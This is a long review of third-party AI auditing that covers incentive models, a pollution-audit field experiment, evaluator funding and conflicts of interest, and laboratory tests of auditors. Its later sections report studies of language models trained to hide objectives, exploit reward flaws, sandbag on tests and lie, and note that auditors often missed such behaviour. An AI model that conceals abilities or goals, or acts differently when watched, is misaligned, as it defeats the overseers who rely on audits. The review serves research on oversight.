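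This result differs from the inspection game, in which doubling the auditor's reward for catches halved the violation rate, because the developer in that game can't see the auditor's choice. It therefore sometimes violates, and the auditor sometimes collects the reward. In this model, companies misbehave only when they know that nobody competent is looking, so there is no catch to reward. Bounties should therefore work better where companies can't judge an auditor's quality in advance, but a frontier developer that spends weeks with its auditor probably can.

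When companies respond to the auditor's quality, the vigilance payment must exceed *C*/(1 − *p*²), where *C* is the extra cost of thorough work and *p* is the cheap auditor's catch rate. The rate is squared because an auditor keeps the payment only if it catches both companies in a race. With *C* = 1, the payment must exceed 1 if *p* = 0 and about 1.33 if *p* = 0.5.

Even a sufficient payment doesn't keep every auditor thorough. Once companies have become safe out of habit, a cheap auditor earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2 (top row of the table), so auditors cut back and unsafe companies return. The scheme also worked less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a concern because so few companies build frontier models. Adding a large enough penalty for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster eliminated cheap auditing for all but the lowest risks. But Bova and colleagues warn that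 nobody would take part if thorough auditors also faced a serious chance of a large fine.

Excessive caution also does harm in the model. When disasters are unlikely and speed is valuable, thorough auditors delay companies that society would prefer not to slow down, and a catch rate of about 0.6 works better than a higher one. If a disaster also harms outsiders, overregulation stops being an important concern once that harm reaches about 20 per cent of the technology's benefits.

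The scheme depends on the government discovering what auditors miss, and the model assumes it always does. If the government instead discovers a miss with probability *m*, an auditor that does a cheap audit and misses a fault loses its payment only with that probability, so the payment has to exceed *C/m*. For *C* = 1, that threshold rises from 1 to 5 when *m* = 0.2, and to 100 when *m* = 0.01. For faults that might cause a rare catastrophe, the government would never discover most misses, so it would have to pay enormous sums or re-examine a sample of audits itself. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies well.

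Hiring two auditors with different knowledge is another way to find more violations. If one catches 60 per cent of violations and the other 30 per cent, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72 per cent. If the weaker auditor finds only violations that the stronger one also finds, the total stays at 60 per cent. The payment scheme doesn't extend easily to two auditors, because when one thorough auditor is enough to keep a company safe, the second earns more by doing nothing (top row of the table).

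### Users who trust only regulators with a good record

In that model, the government that pays for vigilance is outside the game and always keeps its word. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) makes the regulator a player with its own interests. The regulator may be a public agency or a private audit firm to which a government has delegated enforcement. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. In the main simulations, adopting a safe system is worth 4 to the user, and each adoption brings the developer 4 in sales and the regulator 4 in funding. Safety costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator either 0.5 or 5, and a developer caught breaking the rules loses 1.5.

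Without additional mechanisms in the model, enforcement always dies out. A regulator receives a payoff of 4 whenever people adopt AI, whether or not it enforces the rules, so regulators that don't enforce them earn more and the others copy them. Harsher punishment of developers makes no difference because no regulators are left to impose it. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and adopt no AI if it harms them.

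Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can instead produce an endless cycle. In one of the simulations, the reward minus the cost of punishing is 1.5. When all users adopt, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. As more developers become safe, regulators have less reason to enforce, much as happens when auditors earn bounties.

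Alalawi and colleagues get a better result with users who adopt only when the regulator has a good record. In their model, a slack regulator then loses 4 to save 0.5, even if every developer is safe. In that case, the regulator does better by enforcing if more than an eighth of users are of this kind. Like a vigilance payment, this ties the regulator's income to its diligence rather than to finding violations.

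Conditional trust fails when enforcement costs 5, because no regulator will spend 5 to keep 4. It can even make matters worse when unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, because conditional users then reject products they would have gained from adopting.

The model assumes that regulators' records are public and accurate. In practice, a careful regulator can get a bad record through bad luck, and a lax one can look competent. Suppose a regulator that enforces has probability *a* of a good record, and one that doesn't has probability *b*. When all users are conditional and all developers are safe, a regulator does better by enforcing if 4(*a* − *b*) exceeds the cost of enforcement. At a cost of 0.5, a gap of more than 12.5 percentage points between *a* and *b* is enough, so the result holds even when records are very noisy. At a cost of 2, the gap has to exceed 50 points. The model also assumes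 that a regulator that enforces catches every violation, but with these payoffs developers still comply if the catch rate is above one third.

Lax and diligent regulators may have identical records. If a disaster is likely only once in 20 years, both will look equally good for most of that time, and users will have no basis for trusting either. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that regulators could register in advance the tests they plan to run on a model, so that people can judge their diligence before anything goes wrong.

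### Users who stop checking

Users may also become careless once things go well. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often. A check could mean verifying a model's answer or looking up how regulators audited the system. Users and developers meet for ten rounds, and users have five strategies:

- Adopt every time and never check.
- Never adopt.
- Check every round, and adopt only if the developer was safe in the previous one.
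- Do the same, but after three safe rounds in a row check only a quarter of the time.
- Do the same, but after three unsafe rounds in a row stop adopting and check only a quarter of the time.

Users gain 4 per round from adoption when the developer is safe. If a check costs 0.5, users who always check get 3.5, those who relax after three safe rounds get about 3.76, and those who never check get the full 4. So when developers are safe, checking gradually disappears. Developers can then skip safety and save the 0.5 it costs them, at the risk of a penalty.

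A small share of checkers can prevent this. With a penalty of only 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from every user. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from users who never check but only 0.39 from those who do, since they leave after the first round. Safety is therefore the better choice if at least about 11 per cent of adopting users check. This share stays fairly low when checks are unreliable. If each check detects unsafe behaviour only half the time, and users who notice it never come back, it rises to 13 per cent. If a check works one time in ten, it rises to 29 per cent. But if users cannot detect the fault at all, they never leave, and no number of checkers makes safety the better choice.

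In the simulations with this low penalty, developers became fully safe when the checking cost was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety and vigilance rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and adoption collapsed. Safe development persisted at higher costs when the simulated users and developers learned from their own trial and error, because random experimentation meant that some users still checked. With more experimentation, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2.

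Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI needs both low-cost checks and a penalty larger than the cost of safety. But in the run just described, low-cost checks were enough even though the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. A penalty above 0.5, the cost of safety, makes safe AI more profitable to build than unsafe AI even if users never check. If unsafe AI is harmful, however, the population can still get stuck in a state where nobody adopts AI and nobody makes it safe. The model has no regulator who might miss a violation, so its "penalty" is best read as the expected penalty. With the 0.4 chance of being caught from the earlier example, the actual penalty would have to exceed 1.25 for the expected penalty to exceed 0.5. Published audits matter here mainly because they lower the cost of checking for users.

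### An agent that audits itself

In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) asks whether users would choose a safer AI agent without a regulator pushing them to. The players are villagers who take their wishes to one of two genies. One genie tries to make each villager believe that the wish came true. The other scores every possible response for greed, ego, aggression and deceit, and may modify or refuse the request. Lewis-Sandy calls this scoring an audit, but it is not a third-party audit because the genie scores its own responses.

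In the model, villagers compare how satisfied they feel and tend to copy whoever seems better off. The flattering genie has the advantage at first, because its users overrate it and outsiders mistake the self-auditing genie's caution for stalling. Villagers correct both mistakes only when enough of them have switched to the self-auditing genie. Past that tipping point it almost certainly takes over, but otherwise the village drifts back to the flattering genie. The result depends on villagers being able to recognise in hindsight that a wish went unfulfilled, and on their telling each other.

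The takeover can do harm because the genie guarantees an improvement only by its own scoring. Suppose it weights aggression at 1 and deceit at 0.1, and one response has 2 points less aggression but 5 points more deceit than another. Choosing that response improves the genie's score by 1.5 but leaves villagers who care equally about both 3 points worse off. An outside auditor who applies a badly chosen standard would have the same problem.

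Lewis-Sandy also finds that the takeover is permanent, but this is largely because the model is built so that nobody tries an option that has disappeared. Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations have the same weakness.

### Language models as players

No human players took part in any of these studies. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game that Alalawi and colleagues designed. They gave three copies of the same model the roles of user, developer and regulator, described the payoffs in words, and ran games of one round and of ten rounds. They tested GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Mistral Large (Mistral).

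The two models gave different results on the main question. In one-round games, making trust conditional on the regulator's record increased trust and compliance with GPT-4o, but with Mistral Large it usually led to no trust, no safety and no enforcement, even when enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. When one of the three players was given a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, most games with either model ended in distrust.

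This is very weak evidence about people, because a result that reverses when one model replaces another mainly reflects the model. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the players may have responded to opinions about regulators absorbed from their training text as well as to the payoffs. The experiment is more relevant to anyone who plans to let AI agents draft or enforce rules, since it shows that the choice of model could affect how strict the enforcement is.

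### Where the numbers come from

Bova, Alalawi and Bashir, each with colleagues, chose their models' payoffs by hand rather than fitting them to data on real companies, regulators or users. Bova and colleagues tested how their results changed when they varied several parameters, including the size of the market, the cheap auditors' catch rate and how readily players copy success. Such tests show whether a conclusion depends on a particular number, but not whether the numbers are realistic. Paolo Bova and The Anh Han co-wrote all three papers and the language-model study, so agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

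The three models also omit bribery and false alarms, although false alarms can greatly raise the required penalty. Bova and colleagues mention that a company about to win a very large market could reward its auditor with more than any government would pay, but they don't model this. Such a reward adds directly to *F* in the condition for an honest auditor. If a developer would pay $100 million for a clean report and the chance of exposure were 0.2, keeping the auditor honest would require a penalty of more than $500 million.

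The most credible results depend on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. For example, an auditor that earns the same however carefully it looks has no financial reason to be careful, and one that is paid only for the problems it finds loses its income when deterrence works. To find out how strongly real auditors respond to these incentives, researchers have to change how auditors are paid and compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

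## Field evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on who chooses and pays pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit to the state's environmental regulator. The plants in the study chose and paid their own private audit firms. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of the plants, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

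The old system had strict rules on paper. Auditors had to hold technical degrees and renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

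### The Gujarat experiment

The study covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the reform and left 240 under the old rules. The reform lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
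- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later, and arrived unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

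Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. In those plants, 56 per cent of the backcheck readings were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported about 85 per cent as within it. The estimated rate of false reports of compliance is the difference, 29 percentage points. Under the reform it was about 5 points, roughly 80 per cent lower.

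The readings for airborne particles suggest that auditors invented numbers that would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Under the old rules, they reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, but backchecks showed that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the reported readings fell just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the backchecks. The reform cut the share of reported readings in that range to 39 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the backchecks.

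In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was less likely to report compliance at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so the difference in reporting was not simply due to more honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reform group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or ordered utilities cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit,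 but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 50 per cent over. This fits the deterrence condition, in which detection only matters if a large enough penalty follows.

The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues consider the extreme readings genuine because those plants had a history of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

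### A reform in one package

Each plant in the reform group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the experiment. Auditors who were only paid more could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. If the regulator only added backchecks, plants would still look for lenient auditors. If it only assigned auditors at random, at the old price, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

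The evidence on two parts of the reform is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reform group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling through the first year. The timing makes the bonus a likely cause, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if a college had recently backchecked one of their clients, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

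The bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the backcheck, not for finding violations, so they could earn it at a plant with no violations. This avoids the problem with bounties in the model by Bova and colleagues, where auditors lose their income once companies behave well.

According to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations and supported the study, Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its rules in 2012 and published a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the findings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the scheme requires random assignment of auditors. A permanent scheme may work less well than a two-year trial. Duflo and colleagues mention that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

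### Finance and other audited industries

Most other evidence comes from comparing arrangements that already exist, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in several American industries. In six of its ten third-party examples, including company accounts, organic food and children's products, the auditee chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, such as nursing homes and clinical trials, the regulator is in charge of the audits and public officials carry them out. Unlike Gujarat's reform, none of the ten uses private auditors chosen by a regulator.

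All six systems in which the auditee chooses the auditor require auditors to be accredited, but this doesn't stop customers from looking for a lenient one. Raji and colleagues cite research on car inspections, in which owners chose lenient inspectors and avoided emissions testing stations that had failed their cars. Familiarity also seems to make auditors more lenient, since an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were less strict at places they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly has a drawback, however, because each new one has to learn how the company works, and studies of rotation in financial auditing have had mixed results.

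Auditors face a further conflict of interest when they sell other services to the companies they audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned consulting fees from it. Raji and colleagues write that the firm's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. They also cite a study in which auditors did worse work for clients that were willing to buy other services from them later. However, another study found no effect on the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

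Credit rating agencies are a larger example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl describes how a bank could go to a competitor if an analyst at one agency refused to give the top rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

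Penalties for bad auditors vary widely. Andersen's customers abandoned it after Enron, but the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only $745,000, according to Scholl. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. An auditor that expects such protection has less to lose from a false report, which makes the condition for honest auditing harder to satisfy. Even a very large loss may not deter an auditor that expects it many years later, if ever.

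### Backchecks on a model's risk

The same conflict of interest can easily arise in AI auditing, but the Gujarat remedy is harder to apply there. In Gujarat, backcheckers used the same equipment and standard procedures as the auditors and compared the results with a legal limit. No instrument measures the risk of an AI model in this way. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

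If an auditor reports that a model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks and a second tester finds that it completed 25, the first auditor may have lied, or the second may have had more time or given the model better software tools. Pollution readings also vary by chance, so a single mismatch in Gujarat would have proved little. Duflo and colleagues could identify systematic cheating because they had more than 500 pairs of readings from plants under the old rules. With only a few frontier developers and a few audits a year, chance differences between AI test results would not average out.

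A second auditor could still check many factual claims. It could rerun a fixed set of questions on a preserved copy of the model, confirm that a test took place before release, or count the employees who had access to the weights on a given date. These backchecks would discourage auditors from inventing facts, but they would do less to expose an auditor that reports the facts correctly and then concludes too readily that the risk is acceptable.

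Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on the reports. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity, though around 30 per cent of plants still submitted none in a given year. If nobody acts on an AI audit, more honest reporting may not change what developers do.

### Who pays AI auditors now

AI assessment organisations are funded mainly by philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR relies on donations. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. So at least one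 non-profit has raised substantial sums without charging the companies it assesses.

Another non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using six companies' AI models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI charged nothing for an audit of Google DeepMind.

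Anthropic pays its auditor directly. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. It said it would fund them because the work was urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has an agreement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. This resembles Andersen's position at Enron, although nothing so far suggests the arrangement has affected Accenture's findings.

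Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe conflicts of interest that can remain even when the company pays the assessor no fee. Specialists often come from AI companies and may still own shares in them, and assessors may hope to work later for a company they are assessing.

Auditors who refuse payment still depend on companies for access. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. In the condition for honest auditing, the auditor's loss from reporting a violation includes future access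 as well as future fees, so even an unpaid auditor can have a great deal at stake.

Developers can also limit an audit by controlling its schedule. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A developer's staff may also hesitate to talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

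### Other ways to fund audits

A developer can influence an auditor by choosing it as well as by paying it. If a central fund pays but the developer still chooses, auditors have the same reason to be lenient. A developer that must pay a fixed fee to an auditor someone else picks can't reward a favorable report or switch auditors after an unfavorable one. Miles Brundage has suggested a similar rule, under which "auditees can pay but not select".

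One version is a pool funded by the whole industry. Suppose five developers each pay $4 million a year into a fund that an independent body uses to hire auditors. A developer that dislikes a report cannot use its share to hire a friendlier auditor. If the scheme is voluntary, the developer could stop contributing, so a compulsory levy would protect auditors better. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to fund a pool together.

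Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. However, choosing auditors at random requires several qualified candidates, and AI has few. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Many concentrate on one subject, such as biology or deception, so there may be only one or two suitable auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to understand a client, but longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become friendly.

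Insurers could also pay the auditor. They have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie point to the origin of TÜV, a group of German inspection organisations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from experience, but there is no such record of catastrophes caused by AI. An insurer's loss is also capped at the policy limit, and the damage to others may exceed it. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them little reason to pay for audits of those risks.

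Business customers could share the cost, much as investors pay some rating agencies. Public money would remove the financial tie to developers but create one to the government, which may want its own country's AI companies to succeed and can cut an auditor's budget after an unwelcome report. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

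### Competition between private auditors

Who pays the auditor matters most for proposals to create a market of private auditors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed one version in 2023, and the non-profit Fathom has a similar plan. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether developers meet them. Developers would volunteer for checks in return for some protection from lawsuits. Supporters expect competition between IVOs to produce better ways of measuring safety.

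Scholl expects competition to produce faster and cheaper approvals instead. A developer wants to release its model soon and with few changes, so it will choose the IVO with the weakest requirements the government allows. A stricter IVO loses business immediately, while one that is too lenient may face no penalty for a decade. Buyers in some markets resist this, as when people buying a building want it to meet the fire code because they would suffer in a fire. But customers of an AI company may prefer a lenient IVO if the harm would fall mainly on other people.

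Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for auditors, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. This is a real problem, though he may overstate it. Auditors could still compete if a regulator gave more assignments to those with the best records, or paid them for accuracy, as in Gujarat. Reputation may also help without such a scheme. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices in Gujarat's ordinary audit market, although the premium was evidently not enough to keep auditors honest.

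Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, agrees that auditors who depend on large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". His answer, CNBC reports, is government oversight, under which an IVO that fails to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence and therefore all of its clients. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between audit firms and developers. A study cited by Raji and colleagues offers some support for such a board, finding that auditors subject to the American board's inspections did better work than auditors it was not allowed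 to inspect.

But licences did not prevent the earlier failures. Rating agencies had government approval before 2008. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors could lose their certification for false reports, but the threat was weak because nobody routinely remeasured the pollution. A body that licenses AI auditors would also need a way to find poor work before a disaster exposes it. It could rerun tests and check factual claims, but to judge whether an auditor missed a dangerous ability, it would need to know how often a competent auditor finds one.

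## Laboratory tests of what auditors can detect

An auditor's catch rate is hard to measure in a real audit because nobody knows how many faults the auditor missed. Researchers therefore plant faults in models, or collect answers they already know to be honest or false, and count what an auditor finds. They can also vary what they give the auditor to work with, which developers and auditors often disagree about.

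*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the case for deep access before most of these tests existed. A model accepts too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones will expose a fault. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. With white-box access, an auditor can search for weaknesses more efficiently, study the model's internals, and retrain the model to uncover dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and the developer's own test results. They argue mainly from what each kind of access makes possible, and leave open how many more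 faults an auditor would find with it.

### Access, data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as one of three resources that an auditor can have more or less of. The other two are data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make, and computing power. Their simulated auditor is a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task, and they measure its computing power by its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

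A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final answer. The next level adds the model's raw score or word probabilities, and further levels add the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues train a probe for each combination of resources and test it on cases not used in training. Combinations that score equally well show how much of one resource makes up for less of another, such as how many extra queries make up for a missing layer.

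The score for two of their three tasks is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a detector gives two lies suspicion scores of 9 and 6, and two honest answers scores of 7 and 3. The lie has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

The share of lies an auditor catches depends on how high a score the auditor requires before flagging an answer, so an AUROC alone does not give that share. In this example, a threshold of 8 flags one of the two lies and no honest answers. A threshold of 5 flags both lies but also one of the two honest answers.

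### Fairness gaps and substituted answers

In the first task, the auditor estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, where the largest possible gap is 1. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

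Access matters little here because auditors can measure the gap between groups from the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is seeing enough of them. Suppose a hiring model's scores vary within each group of applicants with a standard deviation of 0.3. An auditor who compares two applicants from each group will typically misjudge the gap between the groups' average scores by about 0.3. With fifty applicants from each group, the typical error falls to about 0.06.

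In the second task, the developer cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different input. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending model treats one applicant and receive its decision on another. When the probe was given only the decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had, since a yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains more information about the model's actual input, but this brought the average to only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had more than the decision.

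In this experiment, the cheating developer hands over genuine internals for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers would be harder than changing one answer, but they did not test a developer that tries to fake them. An auditor that runs its own copy of the model would avoid the problem, as long as the copy is the same as the model in use.

### Detecting a language model's lies

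The third task comes closest to frontier AI. It uses four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A user asks whether a statement is true, and separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe sees the question and the reply but not the instructions. A reply counts as a lie if the instructions called for deception and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The average AUROCs were:

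| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using 3,000 transcripts without the model's internals gave slightly worse results than using 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. The best result needed both the larger set of transcripts and access to internals. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, so for this task a developer could keep most of the model's internals private without weakening the audit much. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

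The results differed between models, however. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. Deeper layers kept improving the results on Mistral's model, and extra data could make up for missing layers. A rule that entitled auditors to one hidden layer might therefore be enough for some models but not others.

These scores are all for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For two of the models, the probes did no better than guessing on lies in which a model changes its answer to a question under similar pressure. When the probes had access to hidden layers, more training examples made them slightly worse, on average, at detecting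 new kinds of lies. A likely reason is that they had learned clues specific to lying on instruction, such as traces of the instruction itself.

A fall of this size would greatly weaken deterrence if audits of developers were equally unreliable. Suppose the suspicion scores for honest and dishonest cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts wrongly flagging 10 per cent of honest cases. The auditor would then catch about 98 per cent of dishonest cases at an AUROC of 0.99, and about 25 per cent at 0.67. For the developer in the running example, which saves $10 million by cheating and has a 50 per cent chance of an audit, the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from about $23 million to about $130 million.

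The lower figure is probably the better guide to audits for unknown risks, because an auditor can't train a detector on examples of a problem that nobody has seen. Even for known problems, few auditors will have thousands of answers reliably labelled as lies. The first two tasks also used tiny models with five inputs. In all three tasks, the probe could at most read the model's internals, and could not retrain the model or inspect its training data.

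### Auditing games

Some researchers have tested human auditors with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. In an early game in 2025, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

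The result favours deep access, but it comes from only four teams. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which might reveal a planted objective to an auditor who never studies the model's internals.

The auditors did poorly in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests despite being able to do better. Another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two. The auditors could read the models' answers, prompt them in any way and examine their internals, but could not retrain them.

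The auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to retrain the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

Retraining was the most useful technique. A single correct example of a test question brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers. But retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The auditors also ran out of time before they had tried it on every model and test. Analysis after the game suggested that they would otherwise have caught the second sandbagger, so time may matter as much as access.

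In each phase, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers. They falsely accused all three honest models in the first phase and two of the three in the second. If those rates held in general, an honest model would be more likely to be accused than a sandbagger, so no penalty would deter sandbagging. Five models and one team of auditors are far too few to estimate either rate, but the result is a reason to be careful about punishing anyone on an auditor's suspicion alone.

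An auditor that can retrain a model may not need to prove sandbagging, because it can bring out the model's full ability and measure that instead. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. Auditors of dangerous capabilities therefore have a strong reason to ask for permission to retrain. But Taylor and colleagues caution that retraining may work less well on a model whose sandbagging emerged on its own than on one that researchers trained to underperform.

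### Automated auditors

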